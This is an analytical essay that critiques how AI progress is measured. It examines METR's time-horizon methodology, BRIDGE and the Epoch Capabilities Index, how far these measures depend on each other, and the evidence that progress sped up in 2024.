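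Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks appear to require more work than they do. If it adds four minutes to every task, then when the true horizon doubles from 4 minutes to 8, the measured one rises only from 8 to 12. A doubling that took 5 months would appear to take 8.5. Once horizons reach several hours, the four minutes hardly matter and the measured doubling time falls to nearly 5 months, so steady growth would look like an acceleration.

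The effect is reversed at the boundary with SWAA. SWAA times leave out the overhead and HCAST times include it, so the step from seconds to minutes looks larger than it is, which exaggerates growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This matters less for the trend since 2019, because that trend covers about thirteen doublings and even a fourfold mismatch between the two collections would account for only two of them.

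Leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks look too short. Contractors often succeeded at these tasks less than half the time, and those who finished were presumably the faster ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore thought they might be underestimating the pace of improvement. In the notation above, b would be below 1.

ErnestScribbler's robustness check in November 2026 covered several of these problems and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Accounting for the small number of attempts and the guessed times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

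The formula explains why the doubling time hardly changed. Even if failures added 28% to the earliest model's horizon and 47% to the latest one's, the trend would include only a fifth of a doubling more growth. The effect on dates is also modest. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, a 47% increase in the horizon equals about two and a half months of progress, and a 2.3-fold increase equals about five months.

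If stronger people were timed on the harder tasks, that bias could move it further. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with public data. If the people on tasks a hundred times longer were also twice as fast, b would be 0.85 and a true doubling time of 5 months would appear as 5.9 months, so progress would be faster than METR reports.

Human failures matter far more if they define what counts as human performance. Kwa and colleagues calculated their contractors' time horizon the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human data to find the task length at which a model is as reliable as the contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50%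 horizon over the same period.

The gap comes more from how the new measure is defined than from disagreement about the data. People's success rates also fall with task length, so the new measure is the point where two falling curves cross. If each new model raises the models' curve without changing its slope β, and the human curve has slope β_h, the crossing point moves β/(β − β_h) times as fast as the 50% horizon. A human slope 72% as steep as the models' would produce the ratio of 3.6. The crossing point is useful, but it is very sensitive to the human curve, which partly reflects contractors giving up to earn more elsewhere.

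For the longest tasks, it is unclear what human completion time should mean. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra pointed out that a project lasting months usually splits into pieces that several people can work on at once. If nearly all such projects split cleanly, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up the project is itself a long task. A colleague at METR proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need. This would affect only the long end of the scale, so it would also change the doubling time.

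### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes the broadest use of human time as a common unit. METR ran almost no new experiments for it. It selected nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and human times that METR could find or estimate. The sources of the human times for five of these benchmarks show how much the timing varied.

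| Benchmark | Human times | Model scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Estimates by OpenAI's annotators | Epoch AI |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | Calculated from the exam's three-hour limit | Epoch AI |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Length of human demonstrations | Public leaderboard |
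| WebArena (using websites) | Public records of attempts | Public leaderboard |

In software, mathematics and science questions, METR found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, with doubling times of 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. METR left video understanding out of the main analysis. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. These scores would have implied a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes.

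Some of the agreement between domains comes from an assumption METR made. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope β. METR then set β to about 0.6, the average on its own tasks. If all of a benchmark's tasks take people about t minutes, a model with score s has the horizon

log₂(horizon) = log₂ t + ln(s/(1 − s))/β

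A rise in the score from 50% to 80% adds 2.3 doublings if the slope β is 0.6, but only about 1.2 if β is 1.2. Borrowing a slope half as steep as the true one therefore halves the doubling time. METR saw this effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the true slope was well above 0.6 and the borrowed slope made growth look faster. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method, but the borrowed slope came from that suite.

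METR also lengthened human times where it knew or could estimate how often people fail. For OSWorld, it divided them by the human success rate of 72%. For the 15-question Mock AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong student's chance of success falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If METR divided by these rates too, the time for the last question rises from about 24 minutes to four hours, and the range of times grows from fivefold to 49-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4. Without this correction, METR's doubling time on this exam would have been about 7 months instead of roughly 3.

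The correction may well be right, because 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten strong students miss. But METR does not apply it to its own software tasks, where it ignores failed human attempts. METR is therefore comparing doubling times that use two different conventions for handling failure, and the difference between the conventions can be larger than the difference between domains.

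In a reply at Transformer, an AI news site, a critic of METR's chart denied that the comparison supports METR's original result. The critic said that annotators had guessed many of the times, that the tasks were just as unrealistic as METR's and that AI companies train their models intensively for all these benchmarks, leaving "too many correlated sources of error". The guessing is a weaker objection, because OpenAI's annotators, the makers of OSWorld and Kwa probably did not make the same mistakes, and a constant error would not change the growth rates. Training for the benchmarks is a more serious problem, because it could raise scores on all of them at once. METR itself warned that researchers may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect fast progress.

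METR used an entirely different method for one domain, Tesla's self-driving software, whose natural measure is the time between failures. It found a doubling time of about 20 months. This slower trend doesn't count against the faster ones, because driving differs from desk work in so many ways, but it does mean that the trends agree closely only across benchmarks with similar methods and similar kinds of work.

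### BRIDGE and a new kind of circularity

Timing people is slow and expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from the models' results. They combined METR's records on the 170 tasks of TH1 with results on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (hacking challenges). They had results for about half of the possible pairs of model and task. They then used IRT to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale.

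To turn that scale into minutes, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of human completion time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line explained 81% of the variation. They used the line to predict human times for the other benchmarks and to convert the ability of the best model in each two-month period into a time horizon, which doubled about every 6 months. They called this "independent validation" of METR's trend.

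The other series cannot validate METR's human times, because its line is calibrated with them. If METR's procedure has an exponent of 1.2, the line is 1.2 times too steep and the doubling time is 1.2 times too short, as in METR's own chart. For this type of error, the correlation between the two series is 1, so the effective number of series is also 1.

The theoretical argument for a straight line is also circular. Liu and colleagues reasoned that ability grows steadily over time and that METR had shown exponential growth in horizons, so ability must be proportional to the logarithm of human time. Their method therefore assumes the METR trend that it then reproduces. The fit to the tasks themselves gives the straight line some support, since it doesn't use release dates. But that fit still relies on METR's tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that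 a straight line is too simple there.

Even the doubling times match less closely than they seem to. Liu and colleagues predicted time from difficulty, whereas METR's horizon depends on how difficult tasks of a given length are. Both directions are legitimate, but fitting the line in the second would make it steeper by a factor of 1/0.81 and shorten the doubling time from 6 months to about 4.9.

BRIDGE's new evidence comes from the other four benchmarks, for which Liu and colleagues added their own runs to public results. The predicted times matched the annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified well, and those annotators were not METR's contractors. Because the prediction could have been wrong, the match supports the link between difficulty and human time within software work.

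METR's comparison across domains shows that the link between human completion time and difficulty for models does not hold outside software. Software tasks that the best models solve half the time take people 40 to 100 times as long as computer-use tasks that the models solve equally often. OSWorld attributes 75% of failures on its computer-use tasks to inaccurate mouse clicks, though clicking accurately takes people almost no time. A line calibrated on METR's tasks would assign both kinds of task the same human time, because models solve them equally often. The computer-use horizon would then automatically match the software horizon, hiding a gap that METR could find only by using human times.

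## The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks like a better check on METR's trend than BRIDGE, because its formula uses no human completion times and most of its benchmarks have nothing to do with METR, although METR's horizons are now one of its inputs. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* noted that METR measures only coding and used the ECI as a "sanity check". In published comparisons, a linear function of the ECI score accounts for 85% to 92% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The shared input may contribute to this fit, and two measures that rise steadily over the same years can fit each other this well without having anything else in common.

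### How Epoch AI builds the index

Epoch AI's list of benchmarks for the ECI has grown to 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. The developer-reported benchmarks are mostly older tests, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), which help to place weaker models on the scale. Developers may publish only their most flattering scores. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, whose operators report both good and bad results.

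Before fitting the index, Epoch AI converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice tests, it sets the score expected from guessing to 0. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. For example, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers were faulty, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest.

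Epoch AI then fits the IRT formula to these scores, estimating each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. The slope determines how many ECI points a gain on a benchmark corresponds to. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, a gain of ten percentage points therefore corresponds to about five ECI points on WeirdML and two on ARC-AGI.

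The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets both the zero and the unit. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and the margin of error for any other model measures the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

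The number of benchmarks somewhat overstates how varied the evidence is. Four of the 59 entries are versions of FrontierMath, although if a model was tested on both an old and a new version, only its score on the new one counts. Ho and colleagues pointed out that splitting any benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because their method treats each benchmark as a single result however many questions it has.

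Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI describes the ECI as an independent product to which it has full rights. The formula doesn't take into account who made a model, so a bias towards Google would have to come mainly from the choice of benchmarks. That choice affects which models score well. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than their overall scores predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken, while several Claude models did worse. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

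### METR's results inside the index

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its staff wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the index did not use METR's benchmarks, "but we may add them in future iterations". None of METR's three task collections is among the 38 benchmarks in the paper by Ho and colleagues either. The current list, however, includes METR's time horizons among the outside leaderboards.

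Epoch AI republishes METR's figures on a separate page, but it now also uses METR's results as one input to the ECI of the models METR has tested. This requires converting a horizon in minutes to a number between 0 and 1, and Epoch AI's account of its preprocessing does not explain how that is done.

METR also helped to develop another component of the index, MirrorCode, in which models rebuild 25 real programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hardest would take a human engineer weeks or months. Epoch AI runs MirrorCode itself, so METR's runs don't enter the index through it, but the index does reflect the two organisations' shared judgement about what makes a good software task.

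It is unclear when METR's horizons became an input to the ECI. In a newsletter on how benchmarks correlate, Epoch AI described the benchmarks it had compared, apparently including METR's horizons, as inputs to the ECI. The related analysis already covered METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the horizons may have been an input as early as the winter of 2025–26. The R² of 0.85 in the paper therefore comes from an index without METR's data. It is unclear whether the index behind the later figure of 0.92, from December 2025, included that data.

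A simplified calculation shows roughly how much dependence one shared benchmark creates. Suppose a model's ECI were the plain average of n equally noisy benchmark results with unrelated errors, one of them METR's. The correlation between the errors in the ECI and in METR's result would then be 1/√n. The 2025 data had about seven scores per model, which would give a correlation of 0.38, while 20 scores would give 0.22. The real figure could be higher, because the fit gives less noisy benchmarks more weight and METR's horizons follow the ECI closely. Dependence from this source is modest for a widely tested model and larger for one with only the four scores that Epoch AI requires.

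The code for the ECI is public, so analysts can remove METR's results and refit the index. They should do this before counting the ECI and the time horizon as separate metrics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts them separately.

### How closely the two series fit

To compare the series, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random 60% of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the other 40%. This produced the R² of 0.85. Because they split the models at random, the line used to predict a 2024 model could have been fitted partly to models from 2025. The result therefore shows that the line can fill gaps in METR's data, but not that it can forecast.

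They also tried predicting the horizon from single benchmarks. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon every time, although its programming problems resemble METR's tasks more than GPQA Diamond's science questions do. Small samples may explain part of this, but the same result would be expected if the fit depended more on covering a long range of models than on having similar content.

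The R² of 0.92 comes from an Epoch AI analysis that Mordi, a writer for the website Aigazine, reported in December 2025. Mordi mistakenly described the horizon as the time a model can keep working, but the reported fit is plausible. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says the logarithm of the horizon was "highly correlated" with the ECI before METR's measure saturated. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an R² above 0.99 with Anthropic's own version of the index.

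Even a very high R² cannot confirm METR's doubling time. If METR's human times were wrong by the exponent of 1.2 discussed earlier, the line relating the horizons to the ECI would be 1.2 times as steep, but R² would be the same.

Converting the ECI's growth into a doubling time doesn't help either, because the conversion relies on METR's horizon. Epoch AI says that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of that horizon at the ECI's launch, and that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days for TH1.1 since 2023.

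The match is so close partly by luck, because the periods differ. More importantly, the five points came from METR's horizons. If METR had measured horizons doubling twice as fast, a doubling would have corresponded to 2.5 points, and the same calculation would have given the faster rate. The doubling time of four to five months that Ho and colleagues derived from their scores is circular in the same way.

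### What a shared upward trend can produce

Suppose that the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon each have a correlation of 0.96 with release date, and that whatever the date doesn't explain is unrelated between them. With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average,

ECI = 0.96 × date + 0.28 × noise A

log horizon = 0.96 × date + 0.28 × noise B

The factor 0.28 is √(1 − 0.96²), which keeps the total variance at 1. Since the two noise terms are unrelated, the correlation between the series comes entirely from the date and equals 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92. Squaring that gives an R² of 0.85, the figure Ho and colleagues found. In this example, a model with an unusually high ECI for its age would be no more likely than others of the same age to have an unusually long horizon.

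The assumed 0.96 is not a measurement, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it. If the two series correlate at r with each other and both correlate at d with release date, the correlation between their residuals (the parts that the date leaves unexplained) is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

An R² of 0.92 means that r is 0.959. The table shows the residual correlation this implies for different values of d.

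| Correlation of each series with release date | Correlation expected from the date alone | Residual correlation if R² is 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | about 0 |

The same R² could therefore occur whether the two series largely agree on which models are unusually capable for their release dates or don't agree at all.

Other capability measures pass the same easy test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) introduced its own index, which had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models and 0.93 with the ECI across 504. The paper added that "Almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." The index's correlation with date is lower than the 0.96 in the example, probably in part because many of the 757 models were well behind the best when they came out. METR mostly tests models near the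 frontier, which should make its time horizons correlate more closely with release date.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced every ECI score with the model's rank, which discards all information about how far apart the models are. The ranks still correlated with the original scores at about 0.97, so a high correlation reveals little about the size of each advance. The post argues that the charts of the ECI and the time horizon are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. It also argues that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models.

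That second argument applies more to the ECI than to METR's horizons, because METR gets the difficulty of its tasks from humans. But the objection about axes affects both, since METR may in effect be plotting an ability score too, as Nguyen and Fithian concluded.

### Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI's broader argument for summing up capability in one number is that different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. It compared rankings across benchmarks that each had at least five models in common with every other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics also tends to rank high in coding.

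Five models is a low minimum, because two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations. Its example is METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can differ more from those of other tests.

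The median correlation between the ECI and the benchmarks in the study was 0.90. This is higher than the correlations between the benchmarks, partly because the ECI includes each of them. If METR's horizons were also among the inputs, their correlation with the ECI would be inflated for the same reason.

In its August 2026 essay, Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why scores in different fields rise together. AI companies may work on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and ensure that every new model improves in all of them. Or a general ability may underlie the scores, somewhat like IQ in humans. A general ability should keep the ECI and time horizons rising together, but if companies work on each field separately, the two could diverge as soon as a company favoured or neglected software, and the ECI would then predict horizons less well.

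### Removing the trend

A better test than the raw correlation would be to fit a line to each series against release date and correlate the residuals. A positive correlation would mean that models with a high ECI for their release date also tend to have a long time horizon for their release date. Differences in real ability could cause this, but so could a shared error, for example if some companies train harder than others for all kinds of benchmarks. A correlation near zero would mean that the two series have little in common except that both rise over time.

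Nobody appears to have published this test for the ECI and METR's horizons. METR's data would also limit the test's precision. With 25 models, a residual correlation of 0.48 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.75. But researchers have removed the trend from other sets of benchmarks.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs remained positively correlated. The weakest correlation was 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

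*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a larger effect using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in many scores. The leading dimension accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and for 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The drop was 14.9 percentage points when the analysis counted each configuration of a model separately, and 24.1 points when it used one entry per base model.

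Another way to limit the trend's effect is to compare only models of similar age. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) split 53 models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. In both groups, benchmarks meant to measure the same capability correlated no more strongly with each other than with benchmarks for other capabilities. This result is less favorable than Epoch AI's 0.79 and 0.68, and it suggests that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what information the benchmark adds.

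These studies make it likely that the ECI and METR's horizons share more than an upward trend, since the strengths of individual models carry over from one benchmark to another. But release date explained at most 72% of the variation in the first study's benchmarks, compared with 92% in the example above. Noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation when release date explains more of the total, so the residual correlation between the ECI and the horizons could well be lower than 0.71.

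### Predictions that came before the measurements

Predicting a horizon before METR publishes it is a stricter test than fitting a line to old results. The analysis Mordi reported in December 2025 included such predictions for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. METR published its horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 later that month and the other two afterwards. But Mordi presented the predictions as the models' actual performance.

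The three models came out within 24 days of each other, so the time trend has little effect on comparisons between them. The table shows the ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the predicted horizons, and METR's horizons after its correction of March 2026. For comparison, it also includes a forecast that ignores the ECI and applies METR's original doubling time of 207 days to o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025.

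| Model | Release date | ECI | Predicted from ECI | Predicted from date alone | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 4.9 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 2.6 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 152.0 | 3.5 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.9 hours |

The ECI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.5 last of the three models, while METR ranked GPT-5.2 first and Gemini 3 Pro last, giving a rank correlation of −0.5. The predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and too low by factors of 1.7 for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The simple forecast based on the date was closer for all three, although it benefited from starting with o3, which was above the trend.

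Three models are too few to settle much, especially with such wide margins of error. The ECI's intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap. METR's first 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the predicted 2.6 hours. Part of the forecast error for GPT-5.2 may come from the change of task suite. The forecast relied on TH1 horizons, and METR's move to TH1.1 raised the horizon of the earlier GPT-5 by 55%. The change does not explain the forecast error for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on TH1 was already 4.8 hours.

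The errors for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 match the specialisation that Ho and colleagues found. An index that includes image tasks and general knowledge should overpredict Gemini models' success at software work and underpredict that of Claude models. Both series could then accurately measure what they cover, but their high correlation over several years would still be a poor guide to which of two current models has the longer time horizon.

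In February 2026, before METR had published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an independent forecaster estimated it by adding newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's framework and fitting it again. The estimate was well above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, mainly because the model scored very high on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had selectively published its best results, and settled on about 8.7 hours. METR's first figure, on 20 February, was 14.5 hours, according to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), and METR later corrected it to about 12. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4 relative to the corrected figure, but well within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

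On the day METR published that first figure, the forecaster added scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and refitted the index. ARC-AGI-2 now appeared easier, so Claude Opus 4.6's high score on it counted for less, and the new fit put OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's corrected horizons were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The refit can't safely count as a forecast because it was made the same day METR published. But it shows that a prediction from a jointly fitted index can change when somebody tests a different model, so a fair test has to use the scores available before METR published its result.

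## Three measures that agree AI progress sped up in 2024

The ECI and METR's time horizons are also the main evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in both and in two narrower indices, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML, and found it in three of the four. The three findings are not independent confirmations, because the ECI includes many of the results behind the other measures.

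### How Epoch AI tested for a speed-up

Epoch AI built the mathematics index from models' answers to individual questions in MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME. It added results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. The WeirdML index uses models' accuracy on each attempt at each task. Epoch AI fitted both indices with IRT and put the mathematics index on the ECI's scale. It took the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

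It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents constant progress. The second was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five curved smoothly upwards. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

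A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, compared the predictions with the scores of later models, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated these steps. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

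The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI also found that the ECI rose 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Several of the upward curves also predicted well, so the data don't show whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

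Testing curves on later data guards against overfitting, but not against a fault in the scale. If ECI points became easier to gain after 2024, the later scores would contain the same fault, and a curve that bends upwards would predict them best. The later ECI data are also not entirely unseen, because the joint fit lets results from 2025 slightly affect scores from early 2024. The pair of lines also had an advantage because it took into account which models were reasoning models, while the other curves used only dates.

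### The overlap between the four measures

The table compares the study's measures with the list of benchmarks that Epoch AI currently uses for the ECI.

| Measure | Results it uses | Are they also in the ECI? | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | – | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | METR's runs on TH1.1 | Yes, on the current list | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME, MathArena | All except MathArena | Yes |
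| WeirdML index | WeirdML V2 | Yes | No |

The mathematics index and the ECI share results as well as tasks, because Epoch AI runs MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME itself and uses the scores in both. The other three measures together account for 8 of the ECI's 59 entries, but at most six of any one model's scores, because old and new versions of FrontierMath never both count. Most of this overlap is as old as the ECI, since Ho and colleagues had already included the three mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML in 2025. METR's horizons were added later, possibly after the April study.

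We can roughly estimate the effective number of series from the inputs they share. Suppose again that the ECI is a plain average of n results, and that the mathematics index is the average of k of them. The correlation between their errors is then √(k/n). For a model with 20 scores, four of them in mathematics, the correlation is √(4/20), or about 0.45. Including MathArena's results would lower it somewhat.

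The same reasoning gave a correlation of 0.22 between the ECI and METR's horizons, assuming that the ECI included them. The mathematics index and the horizons share no tasks, so their correlation is 0. The three correlations average 0.22, and the effective number of series is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.22), or about 2.1. The three measures therefore provide about two separate pieces of evidence for a speed-up, one from METR's software tasks and one from mathematics tests. The ECI's other benchmarks add some breadth, but much of their information also comes from programming and mathematics.

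Even an effective number of 2.1 is probably too high, because the calculation covers only errors specific to individual benchmarks. AI companies train heavily for coding and mathematics, which could make all three measures overstate general progress. If this shared error accounted for half of the error variance in each measure, the average correlation would rise to 0.61 and the effective number would fall to about 1.35. The one-half is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the size of the shared error.

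The studies also share an analyst. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Alexander Barry listed both Epoch AI's April study and METR's note on modelling assumptions among his recent work. He called the evidence for a speed-up "pretty conclusive", and joined Epoch AI in May 2026 to manage the ECI. His involvement can't introduce errors into METR's runs, but Epoch AI used one procedure for all four measures, so a weakness in how it compared the curves would affect every result.

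### WeirdML, the exception

A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggested that the benchmark's unusual restrictions might explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused recent training on such conditions.

Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. It needed at least four or five data points to fit the curves, so the WeirdML predictions start in January 2025, when the first reasoning models were already out. The predictions for METR's horizons start in January 2024 and those for the ECI in June 2024. A straight line fitted to the earliest data on those two measures would not predict a jump when reasoning models arrived, whereas the earliest data used for WeirdML could already include the jump.

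WeirdML's creator, Håvard Tveit Ihle, converted the benchmark's scores into time horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons*. Ihle could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long each task would take a typical AI researcher. The horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. Ihle saw no change in the trend in spring 2024, but had data on only a couple of models from before then.

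Ihle's own guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times shorter than the language models' estimates, and adjusting all the times to match these guesses lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The human times are therefore uncertain. Ihle and Epoch AI used results from the same benchmark, so the finding that WeirdML shows no bend is not a second piece of evidence against a speed-up. The evidence is closer to two measures for a speed-up and one against than to three for and one against, and the one against has little data.

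### The April 2024 break in earlier studies

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues had found a similar speed-up. They fitted a line with one bend to the capability scores of the leading models. The bend came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95.

Ho and colleagues set a factor of 2 as their threshold for detecting an acceleration, so this one narrowly missed it. When they ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the procedure caught every real acceleration, a detection would therefore be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one.

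In a later analysis covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the ECI scores of 17 record-setting models. The growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3- to 3.1-fold. One statistical comparison favoured the bent line over a straight one by 5.7:1.

Multiplying 2.6 by 5.7 would give odds of about 15:1, but would count much of the same data twice. All but five of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used are still in the ECI, a few in newer versions. Their result, the later analysis and the ECI part of the April 2026 study all analyze the same series, so we would expect the first two to place the bend in the same month.

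METR's horizons are a more independent comparison. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that their growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, and called the ECI's 90% rise in April 2024 "consistent" with this. But the rise in METR's data was less than half as large and came six months later, outside the 90% interval for the date of the ECI's rise (March 2023 to August 2024). The similar timing is also weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated changes in growth rate, each equally likely to fall anywhere in a three-year period, would be within six months of each other about 31% of the time.

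The interval for the ECI's bend creates a puzzle, because it ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Taken literally, this would rule them out as the cause. But a bent line has to be continuous, so it can't show a sudden jump. If progress jumps and then continues at a steeper rate, the steeper line, extended backwards, meets the old one before the jump happened. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, the meeting point is earlier by

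jump in points / (14 − 6) years

The best ECI score rose from 132.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to 136.4 with o1-mini in September. Growth at 6 points a year would account for about 1.8 of those 4.1 points, leaving a jump of about 2.3. If progress sped up in September, a jump of that size would make the bend appear about three and a half months earlier, at the end of May. That is later than the best estimate of 8 April but well inside the interval, so the ECI's bend is compatible with a real change in September.

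### Could the scales have produced the bend?

The critic who called the ECI and time-horizon charts the same picture with different vertical axes has also questioned whether progress sped up. The critic suggests that both scales could have become distorted at about the same point, in which case they would agree because they share a measurement error.

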